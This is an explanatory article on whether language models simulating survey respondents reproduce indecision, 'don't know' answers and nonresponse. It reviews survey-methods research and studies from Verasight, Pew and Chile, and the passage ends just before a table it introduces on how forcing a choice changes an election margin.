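# Can Language Models Reproduce Indecision and Nonresponse When Simulating the Public?

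## What is a simulated public, and what does "don't know" mean in a real survey?

A simulated public is a set of survey answers that a language model produces to stand in for those of a real population. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it to answer a survey question as that person would, and repeats this with hundreds or thousands of other descriptions. The totals then look like poll results. In market research, scholars have proposed using such samples mainly in the early stages of a project, such as pretesting questions and running pilots. Some companies go further and ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people. Pew Research Center does not. In its *Q&A* on threats to polling, the pollster Courtney Kennedy argues that polls exist to let people speak for themselves. She also points to studies finding that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican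 views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

A simulated public may also leave out people who have no opinion to give. In real surveys, these people answer "don't know" or "not sure", skip the question, or tell the interviewer they would rather not say. They may be a few percent of the sample on a familiar topic, but they can be the majority on an obscure one. A simulation without them would overstate how many people hold views.

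The method is usually called silicon sampling, a name that goes back to *Out of One, Many*, by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023). They used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to build what they called silicon samples. They looked for a property they named algorithmic fidelity, meaning that when the model is given a person's background, its answers should follow the same patterns as those of real people with that background.

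### From persona to topline

A simulated interview starts with a persona, a description of the person the model will play. It might be a 58-year-old white woman from Ohio who finished high school, leans Republican, goes to church most weeks and follows politics now and then. Argyle and colleagues took their personas from real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, so every simulated respondent had a human counterpart. For some questions, they wrote the persona as short first-person statements. For others, they used a mock interview transcript in which the earlier exchanges gave the person's details and the model had to complete the last one.

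Suppose the researcher then asks whether the respondent favors or opposes raising the federal minimum wage to $15, and offers the options "favor", "oppose" and "not sure". The model, playing the woman from Ohio, replies "oppose". The researcher records the answer and moves on to the next persona. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes this standard procedure as resting on the assumption that each call to the model is one random draw from the answers that people fitting the persona would give. Researchers can also get answers in other ways, such as reading off the probability the model assigns to each option, and the choice of method affects the result.

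The 1,000 personas give the researcher 1,000 answers, which usually need weighting. If 600 of the personas are college graduates but graduates make up only 40 percent of the population, each graduate's answer should count for two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate's for one and a half. Suppose 60 percent of the simulated graduates favor the increase, 32 percent oppose it and 8 percent are not sure, while non-graduates split 45, 35 and 20. Weighting lowers support for the increase from 54 percent to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51 percent. The weighted topline, or the percentage of the whole sample that gives each answer, is 51 percent in favor, 34 percent opposed and 15 percent not sure. These numbers are made up, but pollsters do the same arithmetic with human samples.

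The overall vote shares in *Out of One, Many* came fairly close to the human ones. Averaged over all the personas, GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote at 39 percent in 2012, 43 percent in 2016 and 47 percent in 2020, while ANES participants reported 40, 48 and 41 percent. But a two-party vote share excludes people who were undecided or did not vote. When the ANES asks people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, it also lets them say that they haven't thought much about it. Argyle and colleagues left this option out of the prompt, coded any reply that matched none of the listed answers as missing, and kept 1,782 of 4,270 cases. Their comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-3 would have chosen that option as often as people do.

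Later work has found that simulated answers match real ones well on some tasks and poorly on others. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs, a consultancy, developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model describes its reaction to a product in free text, and software converts the text into a rating by measuring how closely it resembles reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked personal-care products with about 90 percent of the reliability of people rating the same products twice. Opinion across countries has been harder to simulate. In a simulation of the European Social Survey, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was about zero (−0.03) when the persona did not mention a country. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, though the correlation varied widely between questions.

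### What counts as having no opinion

A person's view may not reach the topline, or the person may seem to have no view, for several reasons. The minimum-wage question can illustrate six of them.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit nonresponse | A sampled person never takes the survey | She throws the invitation letter away |
| Item nonresponse | She takes the survey but skips this question or refuses to answer it | She clicks "next" without choosing anything |
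| Don't-know answer | She chooses or volunteers "don't know", "not sure" or "no opinion" | "Not sure" |
| Undecided | She is engaged with the choice and has not settled it | She has read the arguments on a wage referendum and could still vote either way |
| Middle answer | She picks a midpoint between the two sides | "Neither favor nor oppose" |
| Status-quo answer | She prefers to keep the present policy | "Leave the minimum wage where it is" |

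Being undecided is a state of mind, whereas the other five terms describe behavior that a pollster can observe. An undecided person might tick "not sure", skip the question, choose a midpoint or name the side she leans toward, so no single response category contains all the undecided. A status-quo answer can also be mistaken for neutrality. Someone who wants the minimum wage left alone has an opinion and may hold it strongly, but if the options are "raise", "keep" and "lower", her answer falls in the middle.

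*How would Americans react if they found out AI was involved?* (Yam and Kennedy, 2025) reports on a survey of 5,023 US adults in which Pew asked people to imagine learning that AI had made a painting they really liked. They could say they would like the painting more, say they would like it less, or choose "not change your views". Yam and Kennedy describe people in the last group as not expressing an opinion in either direction. That is a fair description of the scale, but a person who says the discovery would make no difference has given a definite answer, not a "don't know".

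Ordinary simulated interviews have no equivalent of unit nonresponse, because every persona the researcher sends to the model "takes" the survey. If the personas come from an existing survey, as in *Out of One, Many*, they already exclude the people who ignored that survey.

How these distinctions are recorded depends on small decisions by the pollster. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 177* (2025), a questionnaire on news habits, handles them differently from question to question. One question asks people who get news from chatbots whether they find it difficult or easy to determine what is true. "Not sure" is a listed answer, coded 3, and telephone interviewers read it aloud. Another question asks how much people trust the AI summaries in search results, and it lists four levels of trust but no "not sure" option. A person on the phone can still volunteer "don't know", which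 the interviewer codes as 98, or refuse to answer, which is coded as 99. A person on the web has no don't-know button and can only leave the question blank, which is also coded as 99. Pew then combines 98 and 99 for analysis.

So the same uncertainty appears as a regular answer on one question and as a missing value on another. Pew also varied how hard it pushed for an answer. On one of two randomly assigned forms, web users who tried to skip a question about listening to podcasts saw a message asking them to answer, and a separate variable in the file flags the attempt. Anyone who compares a simulated public with data like these must decide whether "not sure" counts as an answer, and what a simulated respondent may do when a question lists only four levels of trust, since a model told to choose from a list can't leave the question blank.

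Opinionation puts the matter into one number. It is the share of respondents who give a substantive answer:

opinionation = substantive answers ÷ all respondents

Don't-know answers, skips and refusals count in the denominator but not the numerator. Middle and status-quo answers count in both. Unit nonrespondents count in neither, because they never took the survey.

In the simulated minimum-wage poll, 51 percent were in favor, 34 percent were opposed and 15 percent were not sure, so opinionation was 85 percent. Suppose a survey of real people finds 42 percent in favor, 28 percent opposed, 25 percent not sure and 5 percent who skip the question, so opinionation is 70 percent. A majority supports the increase in the simulated poll but not in the real one. If an analyst drops everyone without an opinion, as analysts often do, this difference disappears, because 60 percent of the remaining people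 favor the increase in both polls.

### Why people say they don't know

The simplest reason people say "don't know" is that they have no attitude toward the issue. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument in 1964, after studying a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Converse saw individuals change their answers a great deal while the totals hardly moved. That would happen if many people were answering at random. He called such responses nonattitudes. If he was right, the people who say "don't know" are only some of those without an attitude, and the rest give substantive answers.

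Lack of information is a closely related reason, although a person can care about a subject and still not know enough to judge a particular bill. Ambivalence is different. In *Educated Don't Knows*, a study of item nonresponse in American surveys, Smith separates people who lack knowledge of an issue, or any feeling about it, from people who stand at its midpoint because they feel pulled both ways. When asked how harshly courts treat criminals, about 7 percent gave no substantive answer, a fairly high figure for such a prominent issue, and people with more education were more likely to give none. Smith suspected that many of these nonresponders were liberals torn between their usual sympathies and their worry about high crime. The nonresponders took liberal positions on several other questions, which gave his explanation some support.

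People can also say "don't know" to save effort. Answering an opinion question properly means understanding it, searching one's memory, forming a judgment and fitting that judgment to the options. Jon Krosnick, a political psychologist, argued in 1991 that many respondents cut this work short, a habit known as satisficing. In a 2002 study of face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990, he and his colleagues concluded that a don't-know option makes this easier. They found that people who could have worked out an opinion choose "don't know" instead, so the researcher loses answers without improving the quality of those that remain. Many survey organizations follow their advice to leave the option out.

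Low effort can also produce the opposite result, an opinion instead of a "don't know". Andersen and colleagues asked German internet users for their views of organizations that did not exist and timed the replies. On average, quick replies were slightly more likely than slow ones to be opinions. Clicking "mostly positive" may be the easiest way to finish a questionnaire, particularly when the screen shows no "don't know" option.

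Finally, some respondents have an opinion but prefer not to share it. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that some Americans polled about racial integration said "don't know" to avoid giving an answer that others would find unacceptable.

### Who says it most

Education is among the strongest predictors of item nonresponse. According to Smith, the rate is typically two to three times as high among people who did not finish high school as among people with a college education. The gap is negligible when people rate their own happiness or satisfaction with family life, small on heavily publicized issues such as capital punishment, and large on foreign affairs.

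Who appears undecided also depends on which kind of indecision one counts. Smith reexamined the panel Converse had used, in which people could say they had no opinion or choose a midpoint labeled "not sure, it depends". Less educated people were about 3.6 times as likely as the college educated to say they had no opinion, a difference of 12 percentage points. The college educated chose the midpoint slightly more often, by about 3 points. A simulated public that merged the two answers could match the total amount of indecision but assign it to the wrong people.

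Women say "don't know" to political questions more often than men do. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu noted this in the early 1970s and added that the gap widened as the questions became more strictly political. Lonna Atkeson and Ronald Rapoport reported in 2003 that the gap had persisted in American election surveys from 1952 to 2000.

People who know and care little about politics also choose "don't know" more often. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports a US experiment that offered half the sample a don't-know answer. Respondents with less political knowledge were more likely to choose it. But when British interviewers asked about an invented Monetary Control Bill, people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely than others to offer a view, while people who did well on a political quiz were less likely to. Personas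 often include education and sex, and sometimes political interest, so a model usually has some of the relevant information, though it may not use it.

### How the question changes the answer

Around 1980, George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. One third of respondents offered an opinion anyway, according to the university's item about his work, *Vanity Fair* (2019). Bishop called these answers pseudo-opinions.

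Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two survey researchers, ran a similar test with two real but obscure pieces of proposed legislation that few people, if any, could have heard of. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that 30 percent of respondents gave a view when the question did not offer "no opinion" as a choice, and 10 percent or less did when it was offered. On real issues, Schuman and Presser also tried a stronger device called a full filter, which first asks "Do you have an opinion on...?" It typically raised the share of don't-know answers by 20 to 25 percentage points over the standard form. Bishop's group generally found increases of the same size, but a much smaller one for a very familiar topic and a much larger one for an unfamiliar topic.

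*Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) repeated the test with three invented issues and attributed the pseudo-opinions largely to pressure to answer, which comes from the wording of the question and the way "don't know" responses are handled. A filter reduces that pressure, but the experiments in *'No Opinion'-Filters* (1989) found that a strongly worded one also leads people to expect difficult questions. Some may then say they have no opinion when they could have answered an ordinary favor-or-oppose question. The filtered figure therefore can't be treated as the true one, since it depends on how the question is asked, just as the standard figure does.

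Online surveys, where respondents have no interviewer to impress, show the same sensitivity. In 2019, Andersen and colleagues asked 1,288 German adults for their opinions of six invented organizations, mixed in with real ones such as Greenpeace and the United Nations. Half the participants could choose "mostly positive", "mostly negative" or "don't know". The other half saw only the two opinions and could skip the question, although nobody told them so.

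| Invented organization | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" shown | Gave an opinion, "don't know" shown |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 7% |

The names matter almost as much as the don't-know option. With a don't-know button on the screen, nearly two-thirds of people still judged the "Environmental Court", whose name suggests what it might do, while almost everybody declined to judge the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name suggests nothing. People seem to respond to whatever cue the name provides, and the response times suggest that most do so within a few seconds. The sample came from a commercial panel of volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for Germans in general.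 But the effect of the button is far too large to be a quirk of one panel, and it agrees with what interviewers found in the United States four decades earlier.

Pollsters have tolerated this partly because the balance of opinion is more stable than the number of people who give one. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, once they set the don't-know answers aside, the split among the remaining respondents did not differ significantly between the filtered and the standard form. Either form can therefore usually show which side is ahead, but the number of people who take a side depends on the form. Since there is no single human rate of "don't know" for a simulated public to match, the comparison is only fair if the model and the people face the same options in the same form.

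### An absent opinion or an unspoken one

Survey researchers still disagree about what a don't-know answer tells them. Bourdieu gave a radical reading in a 1972 lecture, "Public Opinion Does Not Exist". He argued that polls wrongly assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions deserve asking. Many questions interest politicians but have never occurred to the people who must answer them. Pollsters who throw out the nonresponses and recalculate the percentages treat them like blank ballots in an election and, in his view, create a public opinion that was not there before. Bourdieu wanted analysts to look at the nonresponses first, because they show which people feel entitled to a political opinion and which have learned to leave politics to others. He saw a less educated respondent's silence as real, but also as a product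 of her social position.

Berinsky's 2004 book *Silent Voices* treats much of this nonresponse as unexpressed opinion. In his best-known result, polls overstated public support for racial integration because some opponents answered "don't know" instead of stating their opposition. On social welfare he found the opposite bias. People with few resources, who tended to favor redistribution, found the questions harder and more often didn't answer, so polls understated support for it. In both cases, the people who answered were unrepresentative of the public, and their views were a poor guide to what the others would have said.

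The clearest evidence that people who say "don't know" really don't know comes from questions that have right answers. Some scholars had suspected that people who give this answer in political quizzes are often cautious but well informed, and would show it if pressed. Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested this in their 2011 paper, "'Don't Know' Means 'Don't Know'," using two national surveys that discouraged some respondents from giving the answer. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions rose considerably, but lucky guessing could explain most of the increase. On open questions, where guessing rarely works, the gain was real but small. This finding does not automatically apply to opinions, because nobody can score a view on integration as correct, and people have reasons to conceal such a view that do not apply to the name of the chief justice.

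Elkjær and Wlezien tested the dispute with opinion questions. In late 2022, they asked 4,810 Americans from an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including vaccine mandates, the estate tax and a cut in the capital gains tax. A random half could also answer "don't know". If people choose "don't know" mainly out of laziness, removing it should produce more answers without changing the balance of opinion. If they choose it mainly because they have no view, removing it should lead them to guess and feel unsure of their answers. Respondents who had the option and did not use it were indeed more confident in their answers than respondents who never had it. One participant answered "don't know" about the estate tax, was later asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

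The "don't know" option changed estimates of public support on only some of the issues, generally by one to three percentage points. But on the more demanding questions it substantially changed the measured gaps between groups, because the less informed groups had contained more of the people who were guessing. Elkjær and Wlezien accept that on prominent issues, where most people have a view, Krosnick may well be right that the option mostly encourages people to avoid thinking through an answer.

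This disagreement affects what would count as an error in a simulated public. If a person says "don't know" about a capital gains tax cut and her simulated counterpart supports it, the model has most likely supplied an opinion she does not have. If she says "don't know" about racial integration and her counterpart opposes it, the simulated answer might conceivably be closer to her real view than her survey answer is. But her survey answer could never confirm that, and a researcher who assumed it would be attributing an opinion to someone who had declined to give one.

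## How often do simulated respondents say "don't know" when people do?

To measure how many don't-know answers a simulation misses, a researcher can ask people and their simulated counterparts the same question, with "don't know" as one of the same set of options, and compare the shares who choose it. *Out of One, Many* could not make this comparison for ideology because its prompt left the option out. Verasight, an online survey company, made it in the summer of 2025. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, reports that 29 percent of the people in a Verasight poll said "don't know" to a question about zoning rules, while none of the simulated respondents did. On approval of President Trump, 3 percent of people were unsure, and the simulated figure rounded to zero.

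Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. But it publishes its prompts and question wording, so other researchers can look for instructions that might have shaped the results.

### One poll and 1,500 personas

In June 2025, Verasight interviewed a representative sample of 1,500 US adults from its online panel. Morris turned each person's age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, income, state, ideology and party into a short persona. One was a politically moderate 61-year-old white woman from Florida who had a bachelor's degree and leaned toward neither major party. Morris prompted the model to stand in for a human respondent and answer as the persona would, using one of the listed answers word for word. The list included "Don't know/not sure", as it had for the human respondents. Morris also varied the order of the approval options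 and weighted both samples the same way.

Of the OpenAI models he tried, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, came closest to the human results. The table compares its answers with people's answers. The middle column shows the percentages recalculated without the don't-know answers.

| Answer | All people | People with an opinion | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump: approve | 42% | 43% | 39% |
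| Trump: disapprove | 55% | 57% | 60% |
| Trump: don't know | 3% | – | about 0% |
| Zoning: limit local rules | 28% | 39% | 59% |
| Zoning: keep rules unchanged | 43% | 61% | 41% |
| Zoning: don't know | 29% | – | 0% |

Three percent is about 45 of the 1,500 people or, as Morris points out, some 8 million adults nationwide. Their absence has little effect on the topline, though, because the simulated public is a few points too hostile to Trump whether or not the analyst counts the people who were unsure. The bigger errors are in how strongly people felt. GPT-4o-mini put 8 points too many in "somewhat disapprove" and 4 too few in "strongly disapprove". The other OpenAI models also hardly ever chose "don't know" on this question, although their average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points per answer. The later models o3 and GPT-5 were less accurate than GPT-4o-mini.

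The Trump result is less telling than it looks because the model was instructed to give the persona's most likely answer. If 3 percent of every kind of person were unsure about Trump, "don't know" would never be the most likely answer for anyone, and a model that followed the instruction perfectly would never give it. The people in the poll gave their own answers, including unusual ones.

### The zoning question

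The zoning question is a harder test. It concerned a proposal from the "Abundance Agenda", a set of ideas for building more housing and infrastructure that Democrats were debating at the time. Morris picked the topic because the debate was too new for the model to have learned much about it in training. Respondents read that some policymakers want to limit cities' power to pass zoning rules that prevent dense housing, and that this would allow more homes but take some control away from the local community. They could choose to limit the rules, keep them unchanged or say "don't know". Roughly 435 of the 1,500 people said they didn't know, but every one of their simulated counterparts took a side.

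Here, unlike in the made-up minimum-wage polls, the real and simulated results still differ when we drop the don't-know answers and compare only those who had an opinion. Among the 71 percent of people with an opinion, 39 percent (28 ÷ 71) wanted to limit the rules and 61 percent (43 ÷ 71) wanted to keep them. The simulated public split the other way, with 59 percent for limiting the rules and 41 percent for keeping them. The model was wrong about both how many people had an opinion and which side was ahead among those who did.

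The simulated 59 percent support for limiting the rules is plausible as an estimate of what people would choose if pressed only if practically none of the undecided would have kept the rules. If the undecided had split evenly, support would have been 28 + 14.5 = 42.5 percent. If all of them had chosen to limit the rules, it would have been 28 + 29 = 57 percent. The remaining 2-point gap is within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points for a random sample of 1,500 and usually larger after weighting. Experiments with and without a don't-know option give no reason to expect such a lopsided split, because removing the option usually changed the balance of opinion only a little.

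The instruction to give the most likely answer doesn't explain the result either. The most common answer among people was to keep the rules, so a model that accurately estimated the distribution of opinion and always gave the most likely answer should, if anything, have exaggerated that side's lead. It would probably also have given some don't-know answers, because people with less education tend to be unsure more often about unfamiliar issues, and "don't know" may well have been the most likely answer for some of them.

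The simulated share who wanted to keep the rules unchanged does look accurate, at 41 percent compared with 43 percent among people. But the totals can't show that the model got the supporters of the status quo right and moved all the undecided into the other camp, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Morris did compare individuals on Trump approval, and found that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of the president had a simulated counterpart who approved.

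He also showed the model 50 randomly chosen personas with those people's real answers to the question. On Trump approval, 50 people would include one or two don't-know answers on average. The examples raised the best model's average error from 4 to 6 points.

Both counts come from a single poll, and the exact figures come from a small model that OpenAI has since replaced. In later studies, Verasight tested newer models and gave them more information.

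### Newer models and fuller personas

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, started again from 1,500 interviews with a nationally representative sample. They used voter records to add whether each person voted in a 2024 primary and that year's general election. In one version, they also added each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. They told the model to reason step by step and tried GPT-5 alongside the earlier model.

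The simulated respondents answered three questions. The questions on Trump's performance and the coming vote for Congress offered "don't know/not sure" as an answer. The third began with "If you had to choose" and asked whether people would rather give most undocumented immigrants a path to legal status or deport them. It had no don't-know option.

Giving the model more information did not reliably help. The best version came within one point of the human result on the vote for Congress, but all three enriched versions did worse than the original on Trump approval, and the one with the most information did worst. Morris and colleagues suspect that the totals sometimes got worse because the model assigned undecided respondents to the wrong answers. That would fit the zoning result, but they published only the overall error for each question, and their explanation can't be tested without the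 don't-know shares.

The immigration question shows that missing indecision can't be the whole problem, because neither the people nor the simulated respondents could answer "don't know". Even the version with the most information was off by 11.3 points. Since the question had only two answers, overstating one side by that much meant understating the other by the same amount, so the simulated gap between them was wrong by more than 22 points. Some of the people may have been guessing, as respondents often do without a "don't know" option, but an error this large would still be serious.

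Verasight then simulated answers about coffee for its *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, and the results were much worse than for political questions. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to send in questions, which ranged from the use of meal-delivery apps to whether respondents thought they could beat a velociraptor in a fight. In December 2025, Verasight put the questions to 2,000 US adults, and GPT-5.2 answered them in the role of each person. This time the personas included the person's vote in the 2024 election.

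The average error was 14.5 percentage points across 52 single-answer questions with 305 possible answers. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4. Morris and Leff don't give a total for don't-know answers, but Verasight's question-by-question tables give results for individual answers. These are some of the results for three of the questions, each answered by about 1,000 people.

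| Question | Answer | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do you unplug from all digital devices? | Daily | 25% | 0% |
| How often do you unplug from all digital devices? | Never | 16% | 0% |
| How often do you unplug from all digital devices? | I would rather not say | 0% | 0% |
| How important is an undergraduate degree in the job market? | Somewhat important | 43% | 100% |
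| How important is an undergraduate degree in the job market? | Not important or unimportant | 23% | 0% |
| How often was it easy to get the health care you needed? | Always | 43% | 0% |
| How often was it easy to get the health care you needed? | Never | 7% | 0% |

"I would rather not say" is the only answer in the table that amounts to nonresponse, and the simulation matched people here, hardly any of whom chose it. The question about devices is easy to answer and not very sensitive, so people have little reason to refuse. A model that never refuses will match people on questions like this even if it cannot predict when they would refuse.

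The simulated respondents also left out many answers that people gave. None said that health care had always been easy to get, the most common answer among people. On the value of a degree, a quarter of people or slightly fewer chose the neutral option, while every simulated respondent chose "somewhat important". The problem was worse on questions that allowed several answers, where Morris and Leff found that the model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of people had chosen. The absence of "don't know" answers on zoning may therefore be part of a wider tendency to leave some options unused.

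Morris and Leff describe the overall pattern differently. They fitted a line through the simulated and human percentages for all 305 answers and found a slope of 0.82. They concluded that the model overstates rare answers, understates common ones and falls back on a more even spread when it is uncertain. This pattern may not hold for "don't know", even though it is a rare answer on most familiar topics, because a slope can mask large errors on individual answers. Across all 16 answers to the three questions in the table, the slope is about 1, even though the model never used ten of them.

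### Don't-know answers on instruction

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), the Verasight team tried to build the best simulated poll it could. Its system, THESEUS, starts with 1,000 adult citizens drawn from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, rather than with people who have answered a poll. This should bring in the kinds of people who usually ignore pollsters. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

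The census data contain no political views, so Morris and colleagues trained statistical models on about 15,000 interviews from ten Verasight surveys to predict each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits. These predicted traits therefore still depend on the sort of people who take surveys. The interviews came from work for a political polling client who was also one of the three authors.

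GPT-5.4 then answered 16 questions for every persona, each with a "don't know" or "not sure" option. It stated a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. For example, a persona with a 65 percent chance of approving of Trump, a 30 percent chance of disapproving and a 5 percent chance of saying "don't know" would add 0.05 of a person to the don't-know total. This avoids the problem with the first study's prompt, because the total can include don't-know answers even when "don't know" is no persona's most likely answer.

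However, the prompt also specifies how common those answers should be. It gives these ranges:

| Type of question | Don't-know share in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Presidential approval and vote choice | 2–5% |
| The economy and the direction of immigration policy | 8–15% |
| Less familiar policies, such as statehood, budget details and third parties | 18–35% |
| How much the person has heard about an event | 2–5% |

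The prompt also describes who should be unsure, naming people who don't follow the news closely, have less education or are younger. It adds that "don't know" should often be their most probable answer on policies they have never considered. One persona is a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, with no more than a high school diploma and an income under $25,000, who did not vote in 2024. Given these instructions, GPT-5.4 hardly has to infer that he might have no view on statehood for Washington, DC.

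The THESEUS prompt gives the model a range for "don't know", one of only three answers to the statehood question. A realistic don't-know share would therefore show that the model can follow guidance about indecision, but not that it can predict indecision unaided. Morris and colleagues stress that the model never sees the survey results it has to reproduce. That is a fair description for the balance between supporters and opponents, but less so for the don't-know share.

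The study reports a single average error for each question, with no separate figure for "don't know". Even so, the averages limit how wrong the don't-know share can be. The human and simulated percentages both add up to 100, so the overstated answers must be too high by exactly as much, in total, as the understated ones are too low. Each group accounts for half of the total error, and no single answer can be off by more than this:

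largest possible error = average error × number of answers ÷ 2

The zoning question shows how close a real case can come to this limit. Its errors were 31, 2 and 29 points, an average of 20.7. With three answers, that average allows an error of up to 31 points, and the don't-know share was off by 29. Applied to ten of the THESEUS questions, including the five with the largest average errors, the formula gives these limits:

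| Question | Number of answers | Average error (points) | Largest possible don't-know error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Cost of the Iran operation | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| More parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 8 |
| January 6 pardons | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
| DC statehood | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Deportation of all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
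| Third-party candidate for Congress | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
| Federal budget | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Awareness of the strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |

On all seven questions with three answers, the don't-know share was off by at most 14 points, less than half the error on zoning. This comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that the guidance prevented an error as large as the one on zoning. The low upper limit on the error for Trump approval is unimpressive, because if about 3 percent of people are unsure, as in the first study, a simulation with no don't-know answers would also be off by only 3 points. For questions with four or more answers, the limits are mostly too high to be informative.

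Unfamiliar issues remained difficult. The prompt names DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation policy as topics that many Americans have never considered. Even with this advice, questions on these topics produced four of the five largest errors. Some of the error may well be in the don't-know share, but at least one other answer's share must also be wrong, because the percentages add up to 100.

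Morris and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce the error. Raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, lowering the average from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The reasoning steps in the published prompt include the advice on who tends to say "don't know", so part of the gain may come from that advice.

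Giving the model current news made its answers less accurate on most questions. The news brief led the model to infer a national distribution of opinion and apply it to every persona, which erased the differences between them. The don't-know ranges could have a similar effect. If the model gave every persona roughly the same chance of being unsure, the total could look realistic while differences by education or interest in politics disappeared. The published results don't break down don't-know answers by group, but they do show larger average errors among Democrats (13.8 points) and Republicans (11.7) than in the whole sample (6.6).

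In an optional version of THESEUS, the model also researches each question and directly estimates the percentage of the population that would give each answer. The system then adjusts the personas' probabilities until the simulated total for each answer is halfway between its original value and that estimate. This improved the results, especially on recent events. The don't-know total in this version therefore depends partly on a forecast for the whole country and partly on the model's predictions for individual people.

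Morris and colleagues suggest that future systems might add a separate stage to predict who has no attitude at all, which would build Converse's idea of nonattitudes into the simulation. Election results could not show whether such a stage worked, because vote counts don't include "don't know" responses. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that simulated polls were less accurate than polling averages in 14 races, but this comparison does not test whether simulations can predict who has no attitude.

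### Evidence from Pew and from Chile

Like Verasight, Pew Research Center has tested simulated respondents. Its study *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Aaron Smith, September 30, 2026) examined digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from detailed data about real individuals. Pew concluded that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Morris had found a similar problem in his first study, where 70 percent of Black adults disapproved of Trump, compared with 85 percent of their simulated counterparts.

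Pew devotes one chapter of the report to how simulated respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. The two are closely connected because a person who has never heard of a bill has good reason to say she isn't sure about it, while the model simulating her may have plenty of information about it. Like Verasight, Pew has a stake in interviewing people, but its test gives an independent reason to doubt that simulated samples can replace polls.

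A study from Chile had more favorable results. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated answers with a national survey of 1,482 adults, interviewed face to face in August and September 2024. The researchers wrote two personas for each person, one with only demographic details such as age, education and occupation, and another that added political interest and ideology. Thirteen models first rated Chile's economic situation in the role of each persona. Four of them then answered 16 questions, which produced 189,696 simulated answers.

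The models did best on questions about trust in institutions such as the police, the courts and the Catholic Church. Some scored above 0.90 on accuracy and on the F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds the people who gave an answer without assigning that answer to others. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick performed about equally well. Results varied widely between questions, though, and the initial question about the economy was not among those with the best results.

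GPT-4o-mini is also the model that gave no don't-know answers on zoning in Verasight's results, but the two studies tested different things. The Chilean trust questions list four levels of confidence, from "a lot" to "no confidence", and the question about President Gabriel Boric lists "approves", "disapproves" and "neither approves nor disapproves". None of them offers "don't know", so the high scores on trust are little evidence of whether the models can recognize a person who has no opinion. González-Bustamante and colleagues also warn that accuracy can mislead when one answer dominates, because a model can score well by predicting the common answer and missing the rare ones. Don't-know answers are usually rare on familiar subjects.

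The Chilean survey also had unit nonresponse. Of the 2,416 people in the original sample, 934 gave no interview, so they have no simulated counterparts.

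## Can models simulate undecided voters and people who stay home?

Unlike an opinion poll, an election produces an official count, so researchers can compare a simulated public with how people voted overall and how many stayed home. In the United States, public records also list who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can check a prediction that a particular person will abstain. They can't check in the same way whether she was undecided in October, because by the time of the count she has either picked a candidate or not voted.

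Before an election, some people have chosen a candidate, some lean toward one but could change their minds, and some have no idea. Others don't plan to vote, or won't say. These groups overlap because many undecided people end up staying home, and people don't always describe themselves accurately. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina, 2024) cites evidence that wanting to give a socially acceptable answer affects what people tell pollsters about their vote, and probably about whether they will turn out. Anyone who turns answers from people or a model into vote shares has to decide who will vote and what the undecided will do.

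### How forcing a choice changes the margin

Suppose a town with 1,000 eligible adults is about to elect a mayor. The invented numbers in the table show how undecided voters will eventually vote and whom people who will stay home would name if they had to choose.

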